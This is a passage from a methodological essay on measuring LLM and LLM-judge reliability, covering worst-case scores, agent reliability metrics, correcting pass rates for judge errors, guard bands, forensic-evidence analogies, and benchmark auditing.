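| Nine are 80 and one is 76 | 76 | 75.5 | 77.3 |

In the second row, the team picks the truly worst condition only about two thirds of the time. The first score is too low on average and the second can be too high, so reporting both makes sense. NAAIMES recommends a similar split when testers search for a model's best performance. As a starting point, testers should adjust prompts on 70% to 80% of the items and report the score on the rest, along with the settings they discarded.

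A **low quantile**, such as the score that 10% of conditions fall below, is an alternative to the minimum. In the example with no real differences, the lowest of 100 scores is 5.0 points too low on average, while the tenth percentile is about 2.6 points too low. Adding more conditions lowers the minimum further but barely changes the quantile. Estimating a tenth percentile takes many more than ten conditions, which can be expensive. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (2024) shows how to estimate quantiles over many prompts from less than 5% of the possible prompt-question combinations.

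**The mean of the worst tail** also reflects how bad the worst results are. *SHARP* (2026), which measures social harms, compares models mainly by their average risk on the worst 5% of prompts. This suits graded measures of harm but adds little to pass/fail verdicts. A model that fails 20% of items and one that fails 10% both get a tail score of zero, because the worst 5% of their results are all failures. If a model fails fewer than 5%, its tail score is only a rescaled version of its average. Measuring a tail average by ordinary random sampling can also take many complete runs, because an agent seldom reaches the situations that lead to its worst results (*Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation*, 2026).

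Tail averages can also protect groups that nobody thought to define. *Assessing External Validity Over Worst-case Subpopulations* (2020) showed that the worst average treatment effect over any subgroup of a given minimum size equals a tail average of the effects expected from people's recorded characteristics. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) provides an estimator, with confidence intervals, for a model's performance on the worst such subgroup. A team could use it to estimate how badly a model might do on any tenth of its users, as far as the recorded characteristics can distinguish them.

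The margin of error depends on the claim. To claim that the model's true score is at least some value under all ten wordings, the team can subtract 1.645 standard errors, or 3.3 points, from the lowest measured score. This gives a limit that holds at least 95% of the time. To claim that the true score is below a pass mark of 80 under at least one wording, the team needs a larger margin, because any of the ten scores could be low by chance. The lowest measured score must be at least 5.1 points below the mark, at 74.9 or less.

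### Twelve measures of agent reliability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrowed from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where rare failures can kill. They tested 15 models (14 in an earlier version) with twelve metrics in four groups:

- **Consistency:** whether an agent gets the same result, takes similar steps and uses similar resources each time.
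- **Robustness:** whether it copes with reworded instructions, changed data formats and failing tools.
- **Predictability:** whether its stated confidence matches its success.
- **Safety:** how often it breaks rules, and how much harm follows.

The agents attempted 165 general-assistant tasks from the benchmark GAIA and 26 airline tasks from *τ-bench*. The researchers left out the other 24 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in them. They ran every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it, and also tried five rewordings of each. In separate runs, they made tools fail 20% of the time and changed the format of the data.

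Accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of model releases, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and barely any on GAIA. Most agents handled failing tools well, but rewording the instructions lowered some models' accuracy considerably. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to attempt a task.

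Some of these metrics are averages that can hide a worst case. The score for robustness to rewording divides accuracy over all the rewordings by accuracy on the original. If an agent scores 80% on the original and on four rewordings but 60% on the fifth, it still gets 0.95. Five runs are also few for measuring consistency. On each task, the metric for consistent results is:

outcome consistency = (2 × success rate − 1)²

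An agent that succeeds half the time should score 0, but with five runs it scores 0.20 on average, because five runs can't split evenly and sometimes all agree by luck.

Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the overall score because they regard violations as a "tail phenomenon" that an average would obscure. But their safety score can also obscure rare, severe violations. It is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of those violations. An agent that causes the most severe harm in 1% of tasks gets 0.99, and so does one that commits minor violations in 4%. The researchers also report violations by severity, which distinguishes the two agents. GPT-4o judged the violations, which the researchers list as a limitation of the study, so the evaluator's worst error matters too.

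In January 2026 NIST released draft guidance on automated benchmarks and asked for comments in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The Princeton group replied in March with *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which draws on more than 500 benchmark runs of the original 14 models. NIST had already written in the draft that high-stakes assessments "may focus on best- or worst-case behavior". The group asked NIST to recommend reporting worst-case outcomes and the distribution of failure severity in every analysis, arguing that a system with rare catastrophic failures may be less acceptable than one that fails more often but harmlessly.

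The recommendation is sound. Small benchmarks can help by revealing severe failures, but they cannot show that such failures are rare enough. Five runs of 26 tasks make 130 runs. If none ended in catastrophe, the catastrophe rate could still be as high as 2.3% by the formula for zero successes, even if all the runs were independent. For comparison, Rabanser and colleagues cite an aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

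### Accuracy ranges in SCORE

Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina (2025), in *SCORE*, replaced the single accuracy figure with a range. The three NVIDIA researchers tested open-weight models on two sets of multiple-choice questions, MMLU-Pro and AGIEval, and on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. All three have answer keys. The researchers varied the prompt (ten versions), the random seed (five, at temperature 0.7) and, for multiple-choice questions, the order of the options. These are the combined ranges for four models on AGIEval:

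| Model | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 75.3% | 77.9% |
| Mistral Large 123B | 65.8% | 75.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 68.8% | 72.4% |
| Yi-1.5 34B | 60.6% | 71.1% |

If each developer published only its best result, Mistral Large would score almost three points higher than Llama 3 70B, but its lowest result is three points below Llama 3 70B's lowest. Yi-1.5's best result nearly matches Llama 3 70B's best, but its worst is more than eight points lower than Llama 3 70B's worst.

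Some of this spread is noise, and the repeats with different seeds help to estimate it. Depending on the model, accuracy on MATH varied by 0.8 to 3.4 points over five seeds and by 2 to 7.9 points over ten prompts. Noise alone would make the range of ten measurements about a third wider than the range of five, which would raise 3.4 points to about 4.5. The largest spread over prompts was well above that, so the wording had a real effect on the most sensitive models.

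A model's accuracy can vary little between runs even when many of its answers change. Across five seeds, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU-Pro varied by only 2.3 points, but the model gave the same answer every time on just 37.9% of the questions. Nalbandyan and colleagues therefore also report a consistency rate, which is 100% minus the test-retest disagreement. Qwen2 7B, the smallest model in the study, had low accuracy on both multiple-choice sets but the highest consistency across seeds.

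Two design choices affect how to read the lowest scores. To vary the order of the options, the researchers put every correct answer in the same position, first all A, then all B, and so on. A model that favours one letter gains or loses far more from this than from ordinary shuffling, and Mistral Nemo 12B's accuracy on AGIEval varied by up to 29.2 points. The researchers also removed a prompt that told the model to reply with a single letter from their multiple-choice results, because it caused a large drop in every model's accuracy. They disclosed the removal and said it was "to avoid making exaggerated claims". But a developer whose software needs a one-letter reply might write that same prompt, and the omitted result would be the most relevant one for them.

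### Objections to worst-case figures

Developers can improve their worst-case figures by testing less, because a company that tries three prompts will usually report a better minimum than one that tries thirty, even if their models are identical. Noise alone accounts for 2.4 points of the difference in the example above, and the longer list is also more likely to include a prompt that really is harder. Companies should therefore compare minimums only over the same list of conditions. Benchmark makers are best placed to supply that list. If the lists differ, comparing a low quantile is fairer, provided both companies drew their prompts from the same kind of use.

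A second complaint is that one unrealistic condition, such as questions written backwards in a test of a hospital assistant, can determine the result. The team can take its conditions from real use, check the rewordings as in any invariance test, and publish the worst condition so that readers can judge it. How common a condition is matters for a claim that a model is dependable, but much less for a claim that it cannot do something dangerous, because an attacker will look for a prompt that works, however strange.

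The most serious objection to reporting a worst case is that untested conditions could produce a lower score. *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) recommends using a model's worst prompt to gauge the lower bound of its performance, but found no shortcut for identifying that prompt. The lowest score among the tested prompts therefore isn't a guaranteed lower bound, and "lowest of ten tested prompts" describes it more accurately than "worst case" without a number.

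If a team draws its prompts at random from a large collection of real ones, it can make a limited claim about those it didn't test. With ten prompts, it can be 95% confident that no more than 26% of the collection would do worse than the worst it observed. With 59 prompts, that share falls to 5%. These figures ignore noise in the scores and don't apply to prompts unlike those in the collection.

Rabanser and colleagues also answer the objection that separate reliability measures are redundant because capable models will become reliable anyway. They accept this only for models close to perfect accuracy, and arithmetic supports this view. An average of 99% guarantees a pass^5 of at least 95% on the same tasks, but with an average of 90% it can be as low as 59%. A high average on one set of prompts also doesn't guarantee good performance on another set.

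### A model results line

The hospital could report its assistant and its judge as follows, with the judge's figure taken from the test with planted dose errors.

> The assistant averaged 80.2% across 10 conditions, which were fixed in advance and had 200 questions each. Scores ranged from 74.0% to 83.5%, with a standard error of 2 points per condition. The assistant scored lowest on questions with spelling mistakes, at 74.0%, and scored 76.5% when that condition was measured again. Of the four sizes of dose error tested, the judge did worst on doses that were 25% too high, passing 86 of 100 replies with that error.

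## How much weight to give an evaluator that fails

A hospital whose judge passes 86 of 100 replies with a dose 25% too high has to decide how much a "pass" from that judge is still worth. The argument for trusting it less has three steps:

1. A score should move a decision only as far as it separates the possibilities, such as a safe answer and an unsafe one.
2. A failed test shows that the score separates them less well than its users had assumed.
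3. The score should therefore move the decision less than they had planned.

### Likelihood ratios

Probability theory has a measure of how well a verdict separates two possibilities. For a "safe" verdict it is:

likelihood ratio = chance of a "safe" verdict if the answer is safe / chance of a "safe" verdict if the answer is unsafe

When a judge clears an answer, the odds that the answer is safe increase by a factor equal to the share of safe answers the judge clears divided by the share of unsafe answers it clears. Suppose a judge clears 90% of safe answers and 10% of unsafe ones. The ratio is 0.90 / 0.10 = 9. If an answer was equally likely to be safe or unsafe before the verdict, the odds that it is safe go from 1:1 to 9:1, and the probability rises from 50% to 90%.

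Suppose an invariance test shows that the judge catches only 60% of reformatted unsafe answers. For reformatted answers, the ratio is then 0.90 / 0.40 = 2.25, and the same verdict raises the chance that an answer is safe to only 69%.

A judge that tosses a coin has a ratio of 1, and its "safe" verdicts leave the chance at 50%. An unreliable "safe" verdict is therefore weak evidence of safety, and it would be evidence of danger only if the judge cleared unsafe answers more often than safe ones. A company that requires good evidence of safety may still hold back a model when its judge fails, but the failure does not show that the model is dangerous.

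A judge's two verdicts can carry very different weights. In the reformatting example, an "unsafe" verdict has a ratio of 0.60 / 0.10 = 6, which still raises the chance of danger from 50% to 86%. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, measured a more extreme case, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 checked short science answers against lists of ten points. It accepted 10.4% of the missing points and rejected only 0.1% of the points that were present. Its "present" verdict therefore has a ratio of about 10, while its "absent" verdict has a ratio of about 900 and is close to conclusive.

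The weight an evaluator's pass deserves also depends on the kind of error. The hospital's judge passes 95% of good replies, 86% of those with a dose 25% too high and 7% of those with a dose five times too high. A good reply is therefore only 1.1 times as likely to pass as one with the small overdose, but 13.6 times as likely as one with the large overdose. A pass is quite good evidence against a large overdose and nearly useless for ruling out a small one.

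A lower weight does not always change the decision. If 5% of the assistant's replies are unsafe and the judge catches 90% of them, 0.6% of the replies it clears are unsafe. If it catches 60%, 2.3% of the replies it clears are unsafe. A hospital that tolerates 1% has to act on the failed test, but one that tolerates 3% can carry on.

### Failed tests that call for no discount

One exception to the argument's second step is when a team has already counted the fault. Suppose a judge would be right 90% of the time but reverses one verdict in ten at random. It is right only 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time, and its likelihood ratio falls from 9 to 4.6. But if the team obtained the 90% by comparing single gradings with experts' verdicts, that figure already includes the random reversals, and discounting it for a poor test-retest result would count them twice.

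A constant error does no harm once the team knows its size, because the team can subtract it. A fault may also be irrelevant to how the team uses the evaluator. For example, if every answer is in plain paragraphs, an evaluator's preference for bulleted lists can't affect the comparison.

### Evaluators that nobody has tested

A stronger claim is that an untested evaluator should not be presumed reliable. The US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) took this position on forensic evidence. In *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), it held that without estimates of accuracy, an examiner's statement that two samples match "has no probative value".

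Taken literally, this is too strong. Suppose a team thinks its untested judge is equally likely to be the good judge from the example above or one that guesses at random. On average, such a judge calls 70% of safe answers and 30% of unsafe answers safe. Its "safe" verdict therefore has a likelihood ratio of 2.3, which raises the probability that an answer is safe from 50% to 70%. An untested judge then deserves about as much weight as the judge that reformatting misled.

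The position is more convincing for an aggregate score because the same judge gives all 200 verdicts. Either the judge is good or it is choosing at random, and the team can't find out which by having it grade more answers unless the correct verdicts for some of them are already known.

A developer who publishes a safety score from an AI judge should measure the judge's error rates, because readers can't do so themselves. The developer could still use an untested judge to choose between two drafts of a prompt, where a mistake does little harm. PCAST makes a similar distinction, accepting exploratory methods in police investigations but wanting a higher standard in prosecutions.

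### Kelley's formula

For numerical scores, a simple way to apply the discount is a formula that the psychologist Truman Kelley published in the 1920s:

estimated true score = group mean + reliability × (observed score − group mean)

For the earlier group of leading models, the reliability was 0.64. If the group's mean is 80 and one model scores 85, its estimated true score is 80 + 0.64 × 5 = 83.2. A high score in a closely matched group is more likely to include good luck than bad, and the formula removes the expected luck. It also shrinks a 3-point lead over another model in the group to 1.9 points, but doesn't change the models' order.

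The result depends on the choice of group. If the same model belonged to a mixed group with a mean of 70 and a reliability of 0.98, its estimate would be 84.7. The formula does not correct for systematic error. If the judge gives a model undeserved points for its style, the formula shrinks them along with the deserved ones.

Zhu's results show why KR-20, a common reliability coefficient, is the wrong one for discounting a judge's mistakes. KR-20 measures how consistently the points on a checklist rank the answers, and it was 0.52 for both Haiku's verdicts and the correct verdicts. Using it in Kelley's formula would therefore pull even a perfect judge's scores almost halfway to the mean. That adjustment makes sense for predicting how the answers would do on a different checklist. In Zhu's simulations, the coefficient for a judge with a fixed error rate of 4.72% ranged from 0.01 to 0.68, depending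 on how much the answers differed in quality. To discount for the judge's inconsistency, a team needs a coefficient from repeated gradings, measured on the same range of models.

### Correcting a pass rate for the judge's errors

When a team knows how often its judge errs in each direction, it can correct the pass rate directly. Rogan and Gladen worked out the method in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to LLM judges:

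true pass rate = (observed pass rate − share of bad answers passed) / (share of good answers passed − share of bad answers passed)

Suppose a judge passes 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones. On average, it gives a model with a true pass rate of 90% a score of 84%, and a model with a true pass rate of 50% a score of 60%. Its raw scores are therefore too high for weak models and too low for strong ones. If it passes 72% of a model's answers, the corrected pass rate is (0.72 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 70%.

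The correction makes the estimate less precise, because the judge's error rates are estimates too. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × b(1 − b)/m₀ + t² × g(1 − g)/m₁] / (g − b)²

Here p is the observed pass rate on n answers, and t is the corrected rate. The shares of good and bad answers that the judge passes are g and b, estimated from m₁ good and m₀ bad human-graded answers. With 200 test answers and 100 human-graded answers of each kind, the 95% margin around the corrected 70% is about 13 points. Ignoring the judge's errors gives the raw 72% a margin of only 6 points. In simulations with this judge, intervals around the raw score almost never contained the true rate, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

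Lee and colleagues also tested the method on votes from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge. The correction reduced the bias for all six models, but the 95% intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. A team can narrow them by grading more answers by hand. It should usually put more of that effort into good answers if the observed pass rate is high, and more into bad answers if the judge makes most of its mistakes on those.

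The correction assumes that the judge makes the same mistakes on every model's answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the correction can fail badly when this assumption is false. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with one shared set of error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points behind, which excluded the true difference.

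Fiedler recommends checking Youden's J, the share of good answers a judge passes minus the share of bad answers it passes. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that can't tell good answers from bad. In the biology test, it was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's. The correction divides by J, so a low value magnifies every error in the estimated rates.

An alternative called PPI++ starts from human grades of each model's own answers:

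estimate = pass rate from human grades + w × (judge's pass rate on all answers − judge's pass rate on the human-graded answers)

PPI++ chooses the weight w that makes the estimate as precise as possible. As J approaches zero, so does w, and the estimate relies increasingly on the human grades. The method therefore discounts a failing evaluator automatically, as the argument for discounting recommends. In the biology test, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, by 14.9 points, but its interval (5.9 to 23.7) did not include the true lead of 4.8. When J is low or differs between the models, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than choosing the method that gives the preferred result.

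### Guard bands

When a score has to meet a limit, a team can allow for measurement error by using a stricter limit. JCGM 106, a 2012 guide to deciding whether a product meets its specification, calls the gap between the official limit and the stricter one a guard band.

Suppose the hospital will accept an assistant only if at most 20% of its replies are inadequate, and the measured rate has a standard error of 2 points. For an assistant exactly at that limit to have only a 5% chance of acceptance, the hospital should set its cutoff for the measured rate at 20 − 1.645 × 2 = 16.7%. If a reliability test then shows that the standard error is really 4 points, the cutoff falls to 13.4%. The table shows the chance of acceptance in each case.

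| True rate of inadequate replies | Standard error of 2 points | Standard error of 4 points |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 5% |
| 17% | 44% | 19% |
| 15% | 80% | 35% |
| 10% | over 99.9% | 80% |

The noisier benchmark protects patients equally well at the limit, but it rejects many more good assistants. A developer whose assistant keeps missing the stricter limit therefore has a reason to pay for a better evaluator.

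The guard band goes on the other side when a wrong rejection would do more harm. A regulator that wants to be sure before declaring an assistant inadequate would wait for a rate above 23.3%. A rate between 16.7% and 23.3% supports neither conclusion, so more testing is needed. A guard band covers only random error, so a team whose judge misses many bad replies should correct the rate first, then set the band using the corrected rate's standard error.

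### Forensic evidence in American courts

American courts have argued for decades about how much weight to give an evaluator with unknown error rates. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told federal judges to check that scientific testimony is reliable before a jury hears it, and listed the method's "known or potential rate of error" as one factor to consider.

PCAST applied a similar standard to methods that compare a crime-scene sample with one from a suspect. It required studies showing that a method is "repeatable, reproducible, and accurate", at measured levels suited to its intended use. If a method relied on an examiner's judgment, the studies had to test many examiners on cases with known answers. Experience, certificates and professional agreement could not replace these studies.

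Two of the seven methods met the standard: fingerprint comparison and DNA analysis of samples from one person or a simple mixture. Analysis of more complex DNA mixtures met it only within a limited range. PCAST found no adequate studies supporting bitemark, shoeprint or hair comparison. In an earlier FBI study, DNA tests showed that 11% of the hairs examiners had matched under a microscope came from different people. For firearms analysis, where examiners decide whether a particular gun fired a bullet, PCAST found one well-designed study and wanted at least two.

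Criticism of PCAST came quickly. NDAA (2016), the association of American district attorneys, argued that the law does not require scientific validity for technical or specialised evidence. FBI (2016) objected that PCAST had invented its own criteria, applied them inconsistently and never said how many studies were enough. The Justice Department said PCAST had overlooked published research.

PCAST asked its critics for any studies it had missed, then replied in an addendum (PCAST, 2017). The critics cited more than 400 papers, but the council had already reviewed most of them, and the Justice Department eventually said it had none to add. The council also explained why it gave little weight to many older firearms studies. In some, the right match was always among the options, so examiners could work by elimination. This design had understated the rate of false matches and inconclusive results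 more than a hundredfold.

PCAST's reply answers the complaint about missing research well, but it answers the legal objection less well because a scientific council cannot settle what the law requires. The FBI also had a point about the number of studies, since "at least two" is a convention, much like the reliability cutoffs for health questionnaires.

### Repeat tests of firearms examiners

A second large firearms study, *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2022), covered 8,640 comparisons by 173 volunteer examiners. They declared a false match in about 0.7% of comparisons of nonmatching bullets and 0.9% of comparisons of nonmatching cartridge cases.

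The researchers also sent out some of the same items again without telling the examiners. Monson, Smith and Peters (2023), in *Repeatability and reproducibility of comparison decisions by firearms examiners*, give the agreement on a scale that runs from "identification" through three grades of "inconclusive" to "elimination":

| | Same examiner twice | Two examiners |
|---|---|---|
| Items from the same gun | 78.3% | 67.3% |
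| Items from different guns | 64.5% | 36.5% |

Monson and colleagues conclude that the decisions are reliable, partly because agreement was higher than chance. Dorfman and Valliant (2022), in *A Re-analysis of Repeatability and Reproducibility in the Ames-USDOE-FBI Study*, rightly reject that reasoning because beating chance is a very low bar. When examiners looked twice at bullets from different guns, they reached the same decision both times for 1,201 of 1,855 sets (65%), and the table of their decisions gives a kappa of about 0.51. *A call for open science in forensics* also complains that the researchers have refused to release the raw data.

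An "identification" can still be fairly strong evidence even though the examiners' decisions had poor repeatability overall. Most of the changes between the two occasions involved an "inconclusive" decision. Examiners wrongly declared a match on at least one occasion for only 26 of the 1,855 sets, and on both occasions for only two.

How strong the evidence is depends on how the error rate is calculated. In one of the two rounds, examiners wrongly matched 19 of the 1,855 sets, or 1.0%. The rate rises to 2.9% if only the sets on which they reached a definite conclusion are counted. In the Bullet Black Box Working Group's *Implications of the Bullet Black Box Study* (2025), firearms examiners and researchers caution against quoting any single overall rate, because results vary with the gun, the ammunition, the damage to the bullet and the examiner.

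### Responses to a failed test

A team whose judge fails a test can respond in several ways, which this table lists from the mildest to the most severe.

| Response | When it fits | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Average more gradings | Verdicts change when nothing else does | Mistakes that the judge repeats |
| Narrow the use | The judge fails on some answers, or only one of its verdicts is weak | Kinds of answer that nobody tested |
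| Send close cases to people | Errors are concentrated where repeated gradings differ | Mistakes that the judge makes every time |
| Replace the evaluator | The judge fails widely and a better one exists | Faults that the new judge may have |
| Disregard the score | The verdicts barely separate good answers from bad | The decision itself, which needs other evidence |

The mildest response that fixes the fault is usually best, though a decision with serious or irreversible consequences justifies a more severe one.

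A judge that looks too unreliable overall can still be useful for a narrower task. The judge that catches 60% of reformatted unsafe answers should not approve replies on its own, but its "unsafe" verdicts are good enough to hold a reply for review. In Zhu's study, five of the 130 checklist points accounted for 25 of the judge's 85 errors, so a team could rewrite or drop those five and keep the rest.

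Sending close cases to people works only if the judge's mistakes show up as close cases. Most of the firearms examiners' false matches did, since a second look would have exposed 24 of the 26. But a judge with a stable preference for the first answer makes the same mistake every time, so these mistakes don't reach the human reviewer. The team should therefore also have experts check a random sample of the confident verdicts. If the experts find no mistakes in a sample of 60, the error rate among confident verdicts is probably below 5%.

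A replacement judge needs the same tests as the old one, because the team doesn't yet know its faults.

Disregarding a score means deciding as if nobody had run the benchmark, rather than failing the model. The US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology recommended something close to this for forensic bitemark analysis, where the rate of false matches typically exceeded 10% and examiners could not agree on whether an injury was a human bite. It also advised against spending much money on improving the method.

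### Whether the errors average out

When a benchmark has hundreds of items, a judge's mistakes on individual answers hardly matter, but only if those mistakes are random.

Suppose two assistants each give unsafe replies 20% of the time. A judge catches 90% of the unsafe replies from the first, which writes lists, but only 60% from the second, which writes paragraphs. If the judge also flags 10% of safe replies, it will flag 26% of the first assistant's replies and 20% of the second's, so the second will look six points safer. Grading more replies will not remove this error, and neither will adding judges with the same weakness.

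### Disagreement between human graders

People are inconsistent too, so it would be unfair to discount LLM judges and treat human verdicts as the truth. When three people labelled edited scientific sentences for Chen and colleagues in 2026, any two of them agreed about 85% of the time. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, retested 72 fingerprint examiners after about seven months and found that they repeated 89.1% of their identifications and 90.1% of their exclusions. The four LLM judges in Ayyagari's reruns repeated at least 90% of their verdicts, so they were about as consistent as the examiners or more so, though on a different task and over a much shorter time.

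People should take the same tests as the AI judge so that their likelihood ratios can be compared. If pharmacists catch 85% of unsafe replies and clear 85% of safe ones, their "safe" verdict has a ratio of 5.7, which is worse than the judge's best ratio (9) but better than its ratio on reformatted answers (2.25).

Mistakes in the human grades also distort the judge's measured error rates. Suppose a judge and a pharmacist are each right 90% of the time and err independently. They agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the replies, so a team that treats the pharmacist as infallible concludes that the judge is right only 82% of the time. If the two tend to make the same mistakes, the judge will look better than it is. Having several experts settle each disputed label reduces both problems.

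On some questions, people can disagree without anyone being mistaken. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* that people disagree about hate speech for reasons worth knowing, and that LLM judges can hide this disagreement because they tend to agree with one another more than people do. A benchmark on such a subject should report how opinions divide, since there may be no single correct verdict to measure the judge against.

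### Noisy evidence or none

Another objection to discounting is that a noisy score is better than no score. This is true for someone who weighs it correctly. A verdict with a ratio of 2.25 is still worth having, and discounting only means giving it less weight than a verdict with a ratio of 9.

A team that has enough human grades to measure its judge's error rates could use those grades to score the model directly. Lee and colleagues worked out when the judge is worth using, assuming that it can grade unlimited answers for free. A judge that is equally accurate on good and bad answers has to be right more than about 85% of the time to be worth using. Even one that is right 90% of the time gives a more precise result than the human grades alone only if the model's true pass rate is between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, though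 GPT-4.1 mini was on AlpacaEval, an easier task. A method such as PPI++ avoids the choice by combining the human grades with the judge's.

People may also fail to discount a score from an evaluator that fails its tests. PCAST worried that a forensic match with no known error rate would prejudice a jury, and a safety score printed to one decimal place could mislead a board of directors in the same way. Publishing the evaluator's error rates next to the score makes this less likely.

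### Consistency without correctness

Critics say that repeat tests give false confidence, because a judge can pass all of them and still be wrong. Chehbouni and colleagues argue that researchers have studied the reliability of LLM judges extensively but neglected their validity. The usual evidence of validity is that a judge's scores correlate with human ratings, but those ratings are often poor.

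In SummEval, the original raters scored fluency from 1 to 5 while looking at five summaries together. Later researchers gave their judges different definitions of fluency, or none, and used scales such as 1 to 3 or 1 to 100. One set of instructions wrongly used "disfluency", a term for interruptions in speech, to mean a lack of fluency. A high correlation between the judge's scores and the raters' scores in such a study does not establish that both measured the same thing.

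The criticism is correct. Failing a test is a reason to give a judge less weight, but passing a repeat or invariance test is not enough to justify any particular weight. A likelihood ratio requires the judge's error rates, which can only be measured on answers with known verdicts. For example, Usami and colleagues' study of 102 pairs met every requirement in the tests with equivalent answers but missed both of its strict requirements for usefulness.

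### Selective testing

People tend to test the evaluators whose results they dislike. A developer that gets a low safety score has a strong incentive to look for faults in the judge, and it will probably find some, because no judge in the studies so far has passed every test. It is less likely to check a judge as closely after getting a high score.

If a developer looks for faults only in evaluators that give its model low scores, the remaining scores will be biased upward, even if every fault is real. Suppose a model's true score is 80 and several judges each measure it with a standard error of 2 points. If the developer finds a reason to discard every score below 80, the remaining scores will average about 81.6.

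A team can prevent this by running the same tests, with the same limits, on every judge before looking at any model's score. If a critic has tested only one judge, the team should run those tests on the others before deciding how much to discount each score.

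## Auditing a published benchmark

Someone with only a benchmark's paper and released data can still check most of what the earlier sections describe. It helps to ask the questions in order, because the later tests use a repeat run with nothing changed as their baseline.

| Question | Adequate answer |
|---|---|
| 1. What decision is the score for? | A named use and the smallest difference that matters for it |
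| 2. What exactly produces the score? | The judge's dated version and instructions, the scoring formula, and the treatment of unreadable verdicts |
| 3. Does an unchanged repeat give the same result? | Regradings of stored answers and complete reruns, compared item by item |
| 4. Does the judge agree with people? | Error rates in both directions, from people who could not see the judge's verdicts, next to the people's agreement with each other |
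| 5. Do irrelevant changes leave the score alone? | At least a change of layout, compared with an unchanged rerun |
| 6. Do real errors lower the score? | Detection rates by kind and size of error |
| 7. Does another judge give the same results? | A judge from another company, with verdicts and rankings compared |
| 8. What is the worst result? | The lowest score over a stated list of conditions, and the judge's worst error |
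| 9. Can outsiders recompute all this? | Public answers, verdicts and code |

An audit can record a test result as "not reported." This means the reader should treat that source of error as unmeasured, rather than assume that the benchmark would fail the test.

### Good answers from three medical benchmarks

Many benchmarks measure a judge's agreement with people by macro-F1. For each verdict, such as "met":

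F1 = 2 × correct uses / (2 × correct uses + wrong uses + missed uses)

Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", so a judge can't score well by always giving the more common verdict.

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) answers question 4 well. Three senior physicians graded 159 answers without seeing the judge's verdicts or each other's. Under their stated rule, the researchers accept the judge if its macro-F1 is at least the lower quartile of the physicians' own figures, or if its 95% interval includes the physicians' average. The second condition is too generous because a smaller sample widens the interval, which makes a poor judge easier to accept. All 159 answers also came from one model, and a judge's error rates can differ between models.

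*ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, covers more models. It compares two separate groups of physicians on answers from 23 model runs, checks the judge against each group on 82,500 decisions, and tests whether the models' results hold up under stricter and more lenient judges.

For repeated runs, *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026) reports average accuracy, its standard deviation, and the share of cases that a model gets right every time. It also reports how often all the runs agree, which also counts cases the model gets wrong in the same way every time. But these figures exclude any case where at least one run gave no readable verdict. If a model tends to give unreadable answers on hard cases, it will look more consistent than it is, so an auditor should look for the number of excluded cases.

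### What public verdicts make it possible to recompute

| Released data | What an auditor can calculate |
|---|---|
| One verdict per item for each model | Scores by topic, and the uncertainty of the gap between two models |
| Two gradings of the same answers | Test-retest disagreement and the judge's standard error |
| Verdicts from several judges | Kappa, differences in severity, and how far the judges' verdicts overlap |
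| Verdicts from the judge and from people | The judge's error rates and a corrected pass rate |
| The full text of the answers | Any test of the judge, by grading the answers again |

Even a single verdict per item is valuable. Suppose model A passes 400 of 500 questions and model B passes 385. From these totals alone, the standard error of the 3-point gap is about 2.6 points, so the gap could easily be chance. The item-level verdicts show that the models differ on only 55 questions, of which A alone passes 35 and B alone passes 20. The standard error of the difference is then:

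√(35 + 20 − (35 − 20)² / 500) / 500 = 0.015, or 1.5 points

The 95% interval runs from 0.1 to 5.9 points, so A's lead is just large enough to be significant. Like other ordinary intervals, this one doesn't account for any preference the judge has for A's style.

When a rubric has several criteria per question, the verdicts on one reply are not independent of each other, just as several judges' votes on the same reply are not. An auditor should therefore use the question as the unit of analysis.

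### HealthBench: how the score works

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, has 5,000 health conversations, many with several turns, and physicians wrote the criteria for grading the replies. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports 48,562 unique criteria and quotes OpenAI as saying that it selected the conversations partly for difficulty. A HealthBench score therefore does not estimate how well a model answers ordinary health questions.

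The judge, GPT-4.1, decides separately whether a reply meets each criterion. Some criteria describe harmful content and carry negative points:

score = points for all the criteria met / total positive points available

Suppose a question's criteria are worth +7, +5 and −8, with the −8 applied for harmful content. A reply that meets only the first criterion scores 7 / (7 + 5) = 58%. If it also contains the harmful content, it scores (7 − 8) / (7 + 5) = −8%.

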